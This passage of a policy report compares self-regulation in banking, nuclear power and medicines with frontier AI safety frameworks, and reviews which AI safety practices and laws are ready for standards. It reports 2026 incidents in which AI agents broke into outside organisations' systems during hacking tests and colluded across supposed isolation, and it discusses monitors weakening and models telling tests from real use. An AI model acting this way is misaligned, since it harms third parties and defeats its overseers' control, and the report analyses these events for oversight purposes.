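Later studies give more direct evidence about the models. In 2013 the Basel Committee compared how 32 large banks assessed the same borrowers. Most of the differences were modest, but in extreme cases they could move a bank's capital ratio from 10 percent to 8 or 12. The economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German banks that had moved their loans to the new system in stages. Loans assessed with the banks' own models had lower estimated risk but higher default rates than loans still under the old system. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans assessed with their own models, which suggests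 that they knew about the risk and left it out of the figures they gave their supervisors.

The Committee responded in Basel III by limiting how much a bank can gain from using its own model. If the standard formula gives risk-weighted assets of 100 and the bank's model gives 60, the bank must now use at least 72.5, a limit called the *output floor*. With a capital requirement of 8 percent, the floor raises the capital the bank must hold from 4.8 to 5.8, compared with 8 under the standard formula. Disagreement over the floor delayed the final package by a year, according to Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed*. Analysts at Credit Suisse had estimated that the floor could use up capital equal to about 13 percent of European banks' lending capacity.

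The Committee agreed on the floor in 2017. Under its timetable the full 72.5 percent applies from 2028, and Britain's rules were due to start on 1 January 2027, according to QuintEdge's *Basel Norms Explained* (2026). The 2028 date is 32 years after supervisors first let banks use their own models. Banking is much better evidence of lock-in than the computing cases, because by 2008 the largest banks had built departments around their models and stood to lose a lot of money if the rules changed.

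Of the three industries, banking comes closest to having a standard that codifies what firms already do, and AI developers now have a similar conflict of interest. A developer tests its own model, and under its safety framework the results help determine which safeguards the model needs. If a law gave those results legal force, the developer would have more to gain from reassuring ones. Legislators could copy the output floor by having an outside body run a standard test and set a minimum level of safeguards that applies whatever the developer's own results are. They could not copy the 72.5 percent figure, because nobody can yet add up an AI model's dangers in a common unit, as supervisors do with the risks of loans.

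### Nuclear power: copying the best plants

Before 1979, American electricity companies mostly ran nuclear plants as they ran coal plants. Their executives watched output and left the difficult daily operations to others, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. The companies shared little of what they learned. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that obeying the regulations was not enough and told the industry to set and police its own "standards of excellence".

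The companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Its first president was a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and INPO borrowed heavily from the navy's approach to training and discipline. It also collected good practices from its members' plants and passed them on. GAO's *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) explains that INPO's criteria are broader and stricter than the legal minimum. However, they set objectives and leave the method to each company. The criteria were well ahead of what most plants did in 1980, although they often codified what the best plants did.

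Much of INPO's work consists of inspections. The Deepwater Horizon commission described how they worked in 2010. INPO inspected each site every two years, with a team of about 20 people who prepared for two weeks and then spent two weeks at the site. About a third were permanent inspectors. The rest were on loan from the industry, some for 18 to 24 months and others for that visit alone. Those on loan for a single visit came from companies other than the one being inspected. INPO then graded the site from 1 to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and read out every grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

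Unlike a simple pass mark, the grades reward sites for improving well above the minimum, which discourages them from slipping down to it. In 2010, about 40 percent of sites had the top grade, and none had received a 5, the grade that triggers a shutdown, since the late 1980s.

Peer pressure works in the nuclear industry because every company suffers if one has an accident. Three Mile Island kept the American industry from expanding for more than 30 years, so the companies had good reason to worry about their least careful member. *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees's history of INPO, is named for this shared risk and presents the institute as a surprising success for self-regulation.

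The companies jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, that covers damage to their plants and the cost of long stoppages. It charges less to insure plants with better INPO grades. A company that left INPO would have to arrange equivalent oversight or risk losing its cover, and by 2010 none had left.

Even so, peer pressure was not enough at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems there in December 1984, and some workers were asleep during their shifts. INPO sent letters and arranged more visits, but was not satisfied with the company's response. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut. INPO then condemned the company's plan for reopening it, and several top executives lost their jobs. Other companies took INPO more seriously afterwards, but INPO had needed a regulator with the power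 to close a plant.

INPO's inspections also gave the regulator a reason to do less. In 1982, the NRC cut back one type of team inspection because INPO was doing something similar, though GAO found no evidence in 1991 that the NRC was substituting INPO's reports for its own inspections. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC also decided against warning companies of a safety problem because INPO had already warned them. The NRC publishes its warnings and INPO does not, so the public was not told about these problems. INPO defends this secrecy by saying plants would be less candid if outsiders could read its reports.

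This may become a bigger problem. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC plans to reduce its inspections, and that its chair justifies this partly by the industry's strong safety culture. But only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new types of reactor had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Most of the newcomers have never built a reactor, and several see membership as premature. In July, TerraPower, which was not one of the nine, became the first developer of advanced reactors to join INPO as an operating member (Marlin, 2026, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*).

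### What the nuclear record can show

American nuclear plants have become much more reliable since INPO began. In 1980 a typical reactor had about seven unplanned emergency shutdowns a year, and by the 2000s it had fewer than one. These shutdowns matter for safety because they put extreme stress on equipment and raise the risk of a serious accident, as David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) explain in *Learning by Accident?*

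It is much harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every company joined, so there is no group of plants without INPO to compare with the rest. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and electricity companies sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved after the sales. A later reanalysis, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected problems with the data and found a much smaller effect, which disappeared when 2008 and 2009 were left out. Researchers disagree about the effect of the sales even though they can compare reactors that were sold with those that weren't, so they are unlikely to be able to isolate the effect of INPO, which covered every reactor.

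The absence of another American meltdown since Three Mile Island is some evidence that plants became safer, but not strong evidence. American reactors had operated for very roughly 500 reactor-years by the time of that accident and have operated for more than 4,000 since. If the risk per reactor-year had never changed, and exactly one meltdown was going to happen in the whole period, the chance of it falling in the early years would be about one in ten.

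The industry has also had at least one close call. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking coolant had eaten away part of the steel lid of the reactor vessel, a vital barrier against a release of radiation. The damage had built up over several years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had stopped it. In a confidential report that later leaked, INPO said the root cause was putting production ahead of safety and warned that this might be a wider problem in the industry (Ideastream Public Media, 2002).

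In the summer of 1984, an NRC team examined management controls at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. A series of equipment failures and operator errors later disabled the system that supplies water to the reactor's steam generators. The inspection had not revealed how much equipment could fail. The NRC switched to inspections in which staff start with the machinery and look into management only if they find a fault. An AI standard that only checks whether a company has good procedures could similarly miss dangerous behaviour in the model itself.

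### How far AI developers resemble each industry

Researchers looking for precedents for AI often choose nuclear power. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls it the most direct parallel among the industries it examines, because of the potential for catastrophe. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that work on domestic AI safety rules is generally optimistic about adapting nuclear safety rules. Some proposals would give AI developers a self-regulator modelled on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). AI is less similar to nuclear power in the conditions that made the nuclear industry's agreements work.

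| | Do all firms suffer from one firm's accident? | Who stands behind the standard? | What can outsiders measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Usually little | Regulators that can refuse to approve a drug | Trial results, but slow harms are hard to trace |
| Banking | Yes, since panic spreads | National supervisors | Daily losses, but not the risk of a rare crisis |
| Nuclear power | Yes, as Three Mile Island showed | A regulator that can close a plant, and an insurer | Emergency shutdowns, but not the risk of a meltdown |
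| Frontier AI | Possibly | Depends on the country, and often nobody | Test scores and incidents, with a disputed link to disaster |

A serious accident at one AI developer could lead governments to restrict all of them, as happened to nuclear power. But it could also send that developer's customers to its rivals. American electricity companies in 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so they lost nothing by teaching each other how to run a plant. AI companies compete for the same customers, and an inspector on loan from a rival would see what the developer most wants to keep secret.

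In these respects AI is closer to offshore oil. The Deepwater Horizon commission supported creating an equivalent of INPO for oil companies, but warned against copying INPO in every respect. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few well-known designs, whereas oil companies keep moving to new conditions with new technology, and may not want competitors to see their equipment. Both concerns apply at least as strongly to AI, where developers replace their models every few months.

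The difference in authority may be easier to remove, since a legislature can create the missing authority. Drug companies follow ICH guidelines because they cannot sell a medicine without approval, and banks need a licence. In most places an AI developer needs no equivalent permission to release a model. Insurers could apply some pressure, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that they will secure only a minimum level of safety where companies are racing to be first or are short of money. The nuclear insurer could ask for more because it belonged to the companies it covered and could rely on INPO's inspectors.

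INPO paid its inspectors salaries that matched the industry's and had a budget of $99 million in 2010, about ten times what the American government's AI institute receives now. AI companies could easily afford the same, but an inspectorate that depends on their money has to be willing to criticise them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

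None of these industries could observe the risk of a disaster directly, and each did better where it found something more frequent to count. Emergency shutdowns were a useful measure for INPO because they were common in 1980, clearly bad for equipment and difficult to hide. Even a simple one cost the company roughly $10 million, according to an INPO executive whom Camacho quotes, so companies had both financial and safety reasons to prevent them. The nearest equivalent for AI might be the number of times a developer's agents take actions their instructions forbid. Developers would first have to agree on what counts as such an action, and outsiders would need access to the records, because a company can hide these incidents far more easily than the shutdown of a power station.

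## Which AI safety practices are ready to be written into a standard

A committee codifying AI safety practice in late 2026 would have much less evidence than drug regulators and nuclear inspectors, who could draw on years of records when they wrote their common rules. It would rely mainly on developers' own published safety frameworks, guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, and several incidents that year in which developers' precautions failed.

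### What the published frameworks share

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks companies had published by December 2025 and checks each for nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks with it (of 12) | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | – |
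| Oversight of the company's compliance | 12 | – |
| Plans to update the framework | 12 | – |
| Security of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Testing for a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

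Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Abu Dhabi-based G42. Cohere has four. Two of the elements found in every framework are easy to satisfy, since a company only has to intend to have some oversight and plan to revise the document. Fewer companies say when they would stop training a model, a step that could cost them a great deal. The two counts for halting may be slightly out of date because METR used an older version of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause.

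The Frontier Model Forum sees the twelve frameworks as a sign of "growing industry consensus". But twenty companies had signed a pledge, first made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to publish a framework, so at least eight of them had not published one when METR counted the frameworks.

The frameworks also differ on which dangers they cover. In METR's list, eleven frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons and eleven cover cyberattacks, but only six cover AI that speeds up AI research. Cohere's framework focuses on harms such as malware and illegal discrimination.

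### Thresholds that cannot be compared

A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. Nine frameworks have them, but the companies define them differently. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology applies when a model gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating a known threat. Microsoft's "high" level refers to a "medium-skilled" person, such as someone with a scientific education. The two companies may mean much the same person, but a regulator could not confirm that from the documents.

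Developers also measure the help against different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. Other developers compare a new model with their own previous one or with a competitor's, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose a company promises stronger safeguards if a model scores 15 points above the baseline on a test of dangerous knowledge, and each new model scores 10 points more than the last. If the baseline is fixed at the level before the first model, the second model crosses the threshold, at 20 points above the baseline. If the baseline is always the previous model's score, no model ever crosses the threshold, and the danger could grow indefinitely without triggering the stronger safeguards.

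*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with established ISO and IEC risk management standards. Under those standards, an organisation considers how likely and how severe a harm would be, and decides how much risk is acceptable. The US aviation rule, for example, requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The AI developers mostly define their thresholds by describing a dangerous scenario in words. They rarely explain why a threshold is set where it is, and they don't show how a test result translates into a likelihood of harm.

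The frameworks are better in some other ways, with methods that general risk standards rarely include. Some use quick tests to decide when a model needs deeper ones, and some test a model with the kinds of tools that users will probably connect to it. A committee could therefore copy several procedures from the frameworks, but not an acceptable level of risk, because the companies have not stated one in a comparable form.

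### Verdicts on seven practices

The table below compares seven practices on how many developers follow them, how good the evidence is that they reduce harm, and whether an outsider could check that a developer was following them properly.

| Practice | Adoption | Evidence that it reduces harm | Can outsiders check it? | Ready for a common standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | High | Indirect | Yes for its contents, less so for compliance | Yes |
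| Dangerous-capability tests | High, but methods differ | Moderate | Partly | Yes for a duty to test and report how, no for pass marks |
| Security of model weights | High on paper | Good against ordinary thieves, poor against states | Partly | Yes for a basic level |
| Incident reporting | Uneven | Good in other industries, thin in AI | Only with access to records | Yes, with a shared definition |
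| Outside testing before release | Uneven | Promising, if testers have enough access | Yes for access, less so for quality | Partly |
| Monitoring of agents | Unclear | Mixed | Partly | Yes for records of actions, no for reasoning |
| Safety cases | Low | Little in AI so far | With difficulty | Not yet |

Wide adoption counts for less here than the other two criteria. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of the EU's Code of Practice in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, arguing that a measure is state of the art if it is technically feasible, its effectiveness justifies the burden, and independent experts can scrutinise the claims made for it. Companies' current practice does not settle the matter. The Future Society, which helped write the proposal, would let anyone submit evidence for a new measure and have the EU's AI Office keep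 a register of qualifying measures.

In their 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues classify each open problem as a lack of scientific consensus, a conflict with established ways of managing risk, or a failure to carry out what people already agree on. Standards are best suited to the last kind, because a committee cannot settle a scientific question by voting on it. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a short list of problems in an area may only mean that nobody has studied it closely, and their review does not cover security.

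### Frameworks and dangerous-capability tests

Publishing a framework is the easiest of the seven practices to codify, and some laws already require it. A standard could list METR's nine elements, and an inspector could check for them by reading the framework. By METR's count, half of the twelve companies would already pass.

It is harder to show that publishing a framework makes anyone safer. Holden Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's policy pushing its researchers to develop better filters is some evidence, but it comes from one company. Still, a framework is easy to publish, and outsiders can hold the company to it. The standard would be more useful if it also required developers to state their baselines and justify their thresholds, which is more than most of them do now.

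Most large developers also test their models for dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum says its members typically test for abilities related to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and some also test whether a model can deceive people or undermine their control. But the Frontier Model Forum (2025) acknowledges that developers use different methods, and that the tests vary widely in cost and in how strong the evidence they provide is.

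The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* sensibly advises its members to consult specialists in the relevant danger, try many versions of each question because small changes in wording can change the score, and test the finished product as well as the model inside it. It also recommends publishing some test questions and keeping others secret, so that experts can judge the test but later models cannot learn the answers. But it calls the science of measuring AI safety "relatively immature" and says there is little scientific consensus to draw on.

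A weak test can make a capable model look safe. If a model completes a dangerous task on 10 percent of its attempts, a test that allows one attempt will usually miss the ability. An attacker who can try 30 times has about a 96 percent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. Testers can also miss an ability by giving the model poorer tools or less computing time than its users will have. Only seven of the twelve frameworks commit the company to bringing out a model's full abilities. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

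Even an accurate test of what a model can do doesn't measure how much harm will follow. The harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, what else they need, and what safeguards they face. In the 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on combining these factors with test results. They add that most tests examine one model in isolation, although developers increasingly run many agents together. They also say that few tests involve enough human participants to show how much a model helps people.

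Two incidents in 2026 showed that safety tests can be dangerous. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A standard that required hacking tests without saying how to keep them away from other people's computers would have left outsiders at risk.

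A committee could require developers to test for the main dangers and to report the number of attempts, the tools and the effort involved. It could also require them to prove, before a hacking test begins, that the model cannot reach real targets. It should not choose the tests or set pass marks, because a test that is informative today may reveal nothing about next year's models.

### Security of model weights

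All the frameworks in METR's comparison except Naver's include measures to protect model weights from theft. Many of these are ordinary computer security practices long used outside AI, such as limiting who can access the weights and recording who did. Auditors can inspect these controls, and hired attackers can test them. A committee could codify a basic level of weight security with some confidence.

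A standard could not codify protection against the most capable state hackers, which RAND has described as not currently possible. Requiring it would force developers to invent technology that has no working prototype. It might make more sense for the standard to set several levels of protection, require the lower ones now, and specify what evidence would bring the next one into force.

It is hard to measure how well security works at any level. A developer with no known thefts may have good security, may not have attracted a serious thief, or may have failed to detect a theft. Simulated attacks help, but they show only what those attackers could do.

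A weight-security standard also doesn't help if the developer publishes the weights. IISD, a research institute that summarised the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, notes that misuse of open-weight models is particularly hard to prevent and trace. For these models, the decision that matters for safety is whether to publish the weights, and that would need a different rule.

### Incident reporting

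A few frameworks include ways to report serious incidents, which Ziosi and colleagues, in their Oxford comparison, count among the frameworks' advantages over general risk standards. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement to share information with one another. Such an agreement can spread warnings quickly, but like the nuclear industry's private warnings, they may not reach the public or companies outside the group.

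The incidents of 2026 gave some idea of how well developers notice and report their own failures. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A 72-hour reporting deadline starting from that discovery would have fallen on 23 July, ten days after the attack ended. Anthropic disclosed its misconfigured evaluations about three months after the earliest of them.

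A reporting deadline therefore does little unless the developer is also looking for incidents. But both companies published accounts of what had happened, OpenAI's in some technical detail, and METR published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack. These reports are good evidence that developers can disclose such incidents publicly. Developers also have a reason not to, since the company that reports the most may appear the least safe.

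The main obstacle is that there is no agreed definition of a reportable incident. Ziosi and colleagues' 2026 review finds that public databases depend mostly on voluntary reports, use incompatible categories and underrepresent failures inside developers. Only a small share of the reported incidents led to any visible response. The review treats this as a problem of putting agreed ideas into practice, not a scientific dispute.

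A definition could begin with a clear case, such as an AI system entering a computer system without the owner's permission. This would cover the incidents at both companies without requiring anyone to estimate a risk. Harms that build up slowly, such as the effect of months of conversations on a vulnerable person, are much harder to define as a single event, so a committee could leave them for later. Reporting is also worth requiring before there is much evidence that it works in AI, because the reports would provide evidence about the other six practices.

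### Outside testing before release

Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessments as a complement to the developer's own assessments, first of what a model can do and then of whether the safeguards are good enough. Outsiders may confirm the results or supply missing expertise "where appropriate", which leaves the developer a lot of room to decide when to involve them.

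Outside scrutiny was among the measures experts favoured in a survey by Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. That is a reason to take the practice seriously, but the survey recorded experts' expectations and did not test whether outside scrutiny has worked.

Research cited in a 2026 review by Ziosi and colleagues suggests that testers miss risks when they can see only a model's answers. Deeper access might include the model's internal workings or information about its training data. Developers worry that such access could leak their secrets, and testers may not want the developer to see their methods. Researchers have proposed secure environments to protect both sides, but have barely studied whether these work in practice. According to the review, experts have not reached a consensus on how deep the access should be.

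The independence of testers can be treated as a problem of implementation. Studies of early audits found that the developer often chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. A committee does not need new science to forbid such a veto or to require disclosure of who paid. Proposals to pool funding or have a regulator assign testers would take longer to carry out, particularly since few organisations have the skill and equipment to test the most advanced models.

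In both 2026 incidents, the models did the damage during the companies' own evaluations, so a rule requiring outside testing only before public release could have come too late. Developers often use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else sees them, and some researchers suspect that they have few internal rules for this. A standard could codify fair terms for outside testers now, but requiring outside testing before risky internal use would go beyond what developers already do.

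### Monitoring agents' reasoning and actions

Developers monitor their AI agents with software, often another AI model. The monitor may check what an agent does, such as which files it opens, or read the reasoning the agent writes down as it works. If something looks wrong, the monitor can stop the agent or alert a person. None of METR's nine elements covers this practice specifically, so it is hard to say how common it is or how thoroughly developers do it.

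METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed that supervision could fail badly. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI identified them as the likely attackers a week after the attack ended. Ziosi and colleagues point out in the 2026 review that monitoring reduces risk only if a warning leads to action in time.

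Useful warnings are hard to get because harmful actions are rare. Suppose agents take a million actions, ten of them harmful, and a monitor catches all ten but also flags one harmless action in a thousand. It will raise about 1,010 alarms, and only ten will be real. Staff may start ignoring the alarms, or the company may make the monitor less sensitive and miss some harmful actions. Monitors also become outdated as models and their users change.

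Outsiders could test a monitor by planting harmful actions and counting how many it catches. This would be fair for familiar kinds of misbehaviour, but not for kinds nobody thought to plant.

Another weakness of monitoring a model's reasoning is that it works only while the written reasoning is readable and reflects what the model is going to do. A developer can lose these properties by accident, for instance if training rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its monitoring of reasoning had weakened. If a standard had made this monitoring the main safeguard, a developer might have kept complying while learning less and less from the monitoring.

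Records of an agent's actions are more reliable than its written reasoning, because they can show that it copied a file even if it never wrote that it would. A common standard could require developers to keep these records, protect them from tampering by the agents, and let investigators see them after an incident. For reasoning, it would be better for now to ask developers to measure how much their monitors catch and to report any decline.

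### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim, such as "this model will not help a novice make a biological weapon", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. One might be that the model failed every test of the relevant skills, and another that the tests would have revealed those skills if the model had them. In AI, the second claim is often the weaker one because the tests are unreliable.

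Several safety-critical industries use safety cases, which are similar to the strong arguments that Anthropic wants every developer to make about its models. But according to Ziosi and colleagues' 2026 review, only a few AI developers have begun to use them, and only for some risks. The review mentions policies at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Engineers developed safety cases for mature systems whose main faults they understood. If the risks are numerous and poorly understood, a well-organised argument may persuade readers that the developer has considered everything when it has not. A reader who checks each claim separately may also miss how small doubts add up. If an argument depends on three independent claims, each 90 percent likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is only 73 percent.

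There are also few agreed rules for judging safety cases, so it is too early to make release depend on one. A better start would be to have several developers each write a safety case about the same narrow risk, then see whether independent reviewers agree on which arguments are sound.

### Too immature to codify, or too weak to copy?

People who want standards to follow practice can cite several reasons to wait. The industry's own body calls the science immature. Companies do not agree on baselines, a developer's monitoring can weaken within a year, and Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because the best ones changed too fast. A standard based on the methods of early 2026 might already be partly obsolete.

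The same facts can support the opposite conclusion, that current practice is too weak to be the benchmark. OpenAI and Anthropic each had all nine of METR's elements, and models from both companies broke into other organisations' systems within a few months. Both companies would have complied with a standard made up of those elements. Codifying the best practice in use might not have prevented the breaches either, since the two companies' frameworks were among the most complete.

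The incidents do not prove that the two companies were less careful than the others. Both companies test very capable models for hacking skills, which creates more opportunities for something to go wrong, and a developer that disclosed no incidents may not have looked for any. The incidents also do not show that the frameworks were useless, because nobody knows what would have happened without them.

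The more convincing reading depends on the practice. Nobody yet knows how to turn a test score into a probability of disaster, so a rule requiring that probability would only produce made-up numbers. But keeping a hacking test away from real targets is an old problem in computer security, and both companies meant to do it. They needed to check that the isolation worked before they started testing. Standard-setters could have required that check without waiting for better science or for the rest of the industry to do it first.

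## What AI laws and official codes have codified and what they have added

Governments began writing safety rules for advanced AI in 2023, when developers had little established practice to codify. Some early rules asked companies to adopt new practices, and several later ones made those practices compulsory. The European Union also passed a law before anyone had written the technical standards it depended on.

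### From a British list to the Seoul commitments

In October 2023, just before hosting the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed nine processes to compare those policies with. Many leading companies had committed to six of them that July, including testing models and protecting their weights. The government suggested two more, monitoring for misuse and checking training data.

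The remaining process, "responsible capability scaling", was the least established in practice. It resembled Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published only a month earlier, in tying safeguards to risk thresholds and preparing to pause if those safeguards were missing. The UK government openly combined codifying with leading, drawing on both practices "that some frontier AI organisations are already implementing" and ideas from academics and civil society.

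None of it was mandatory, and the government warned that some of the ideas might prove infeasible or undesirable. Listing untested ideas this way does little harm, because companies can drop any they find useless, but they can also ignore the useful ones. For example, the government recommended that thresholds be specific enough for observers with the same information to agree on whether a model had crossed one. Two years later, most developers still defined their thresholds by describing a dangerous scenario in words.

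At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made capability scaling a promise with a deadline. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that sixteen companies signed at first, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others had joined by February 2025. The original signatories each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit that February. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

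Of the sixteen companies that signed, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published a framework, and Google DeepMind's was four days old. The commitments therefore codified what three companies did, and the other thirteen agreed to catch up, much as they would under a 30-day floor in the earlier example of five developers. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks. Some of the nine new ones might have appeared anyway, but several came out in the days before the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline mattered.

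Developers were worse at keeping promises that required more than publishing a document. Four had agreed at Bletchley to let the British institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly noted a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given it this access.

The quality of the frameworks is also in doubt. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington research centre's comparison of American and international rules, cites several critical assessments. SaferAI, a non-profit, rated every company with a published framework as weak or very weak at managing risk, and the best scored 34 percent. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, found that only three of seven firms reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. Both groups chose their own criteria, so the grades are partly matters of opinion,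 but the small number of firms reporting such tests is harder to dismiss.

### What the EU's Code added

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Act leaves the details open, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to work them out. They published the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

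The Code frequently refers to the state of the art, which its glossary places beyond best practice. The glossary treats best practice as what the providers of these models already accept, so a developer that did everything its rivals did could still fall short of the state of the art.

Much of the chapter is nevertheless familiar. Signatories write a framework, divide each risk into levels, or tiers, and plan safeguards for each one. Most of the twelve companies in METR's comparison already did something similar. The Code goes beyond common practice mainly in what companies must justify and whom they must tell:

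- The framework must include "a description and justification" of how the company decides that a risk is acceptable, something developers had rarely justified.
- The company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. If a developer expects to reach the next tier in nine months, the regulator can ask whether the safeguards for that tier will be ready by then.
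- The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, must receive access to the unredacted framework within five business days of its confirmation.
- The yearly reassessment of the framework must also cover whether the company has followed it, with reasons for any departures.

The Code also requires outside evaluators, which was its most disputed addition. According to CSIS, a developer may skip them if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it cannot find adequate experts. Companies objected that the requirement went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped lead the drafting, replied that they should not "grade their own homework". The exceptions still allow some self-evaluation, since a developer that improves its models in small steps could keep claiming that each new one is similar to the last.

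Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter. Meta did not sign, and complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went further than the Act. Its framework had all nine of METR's elements, so it did not obviously have more to change than the other companies.

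Most of the others had a practical reason to sign. The Act's duties apply to a provider whether it signs or not, and following the Code is a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, though not conclusive proof of it. This statutory backing makes the Code quite different from the Seoul commitments, which are also voluntary.

The Code may soon be out of date. Its drafters assumed that the safety chapter would apply to between 5 and 15 companies, but the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and hundreds of models could exceed that threshold within a few years. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters asked the Commission to update the threshold and review the chapter regularly, for example every two years.

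### The Code's first months of enforcement

The Commission could not investigate or fine these companies until 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents happened three weeks earlier, and Anthropic's misconfigured tests dated back to April. Both companies had signed the Code. Signing did not prevent the breaches, but they are weak evidence of how well the Code works when a regulator can enforce it.

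The AI Office sent its first formal questions that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Act allows extra time for models released before August 2025, so some of these companies may not have been late. Still, many had evidently not adopted this unfamiliar duty while nobody could enforce it.

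In October the Commission was investigating the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Code does not resolve these doubts. Its recitals, which explain its aims, refer to the "entire model lifecycle", including development before a model reaches the market, and the framework must take account of models still in development. But the full risk assessment is due only before release, and a company may run a dangerous hacking test months earlier.

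According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by late November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, The Future Society and others urged EU leaders to go beyond questions if necessary and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, so the EU needs its own means of checking.

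A requirement for forecasts and justified thresholds helps only if the regulator has staff who can recognise a poor forecast or a weak justification. The drafters anticipated this problem in 2025, when they recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

### A law that came before its standards

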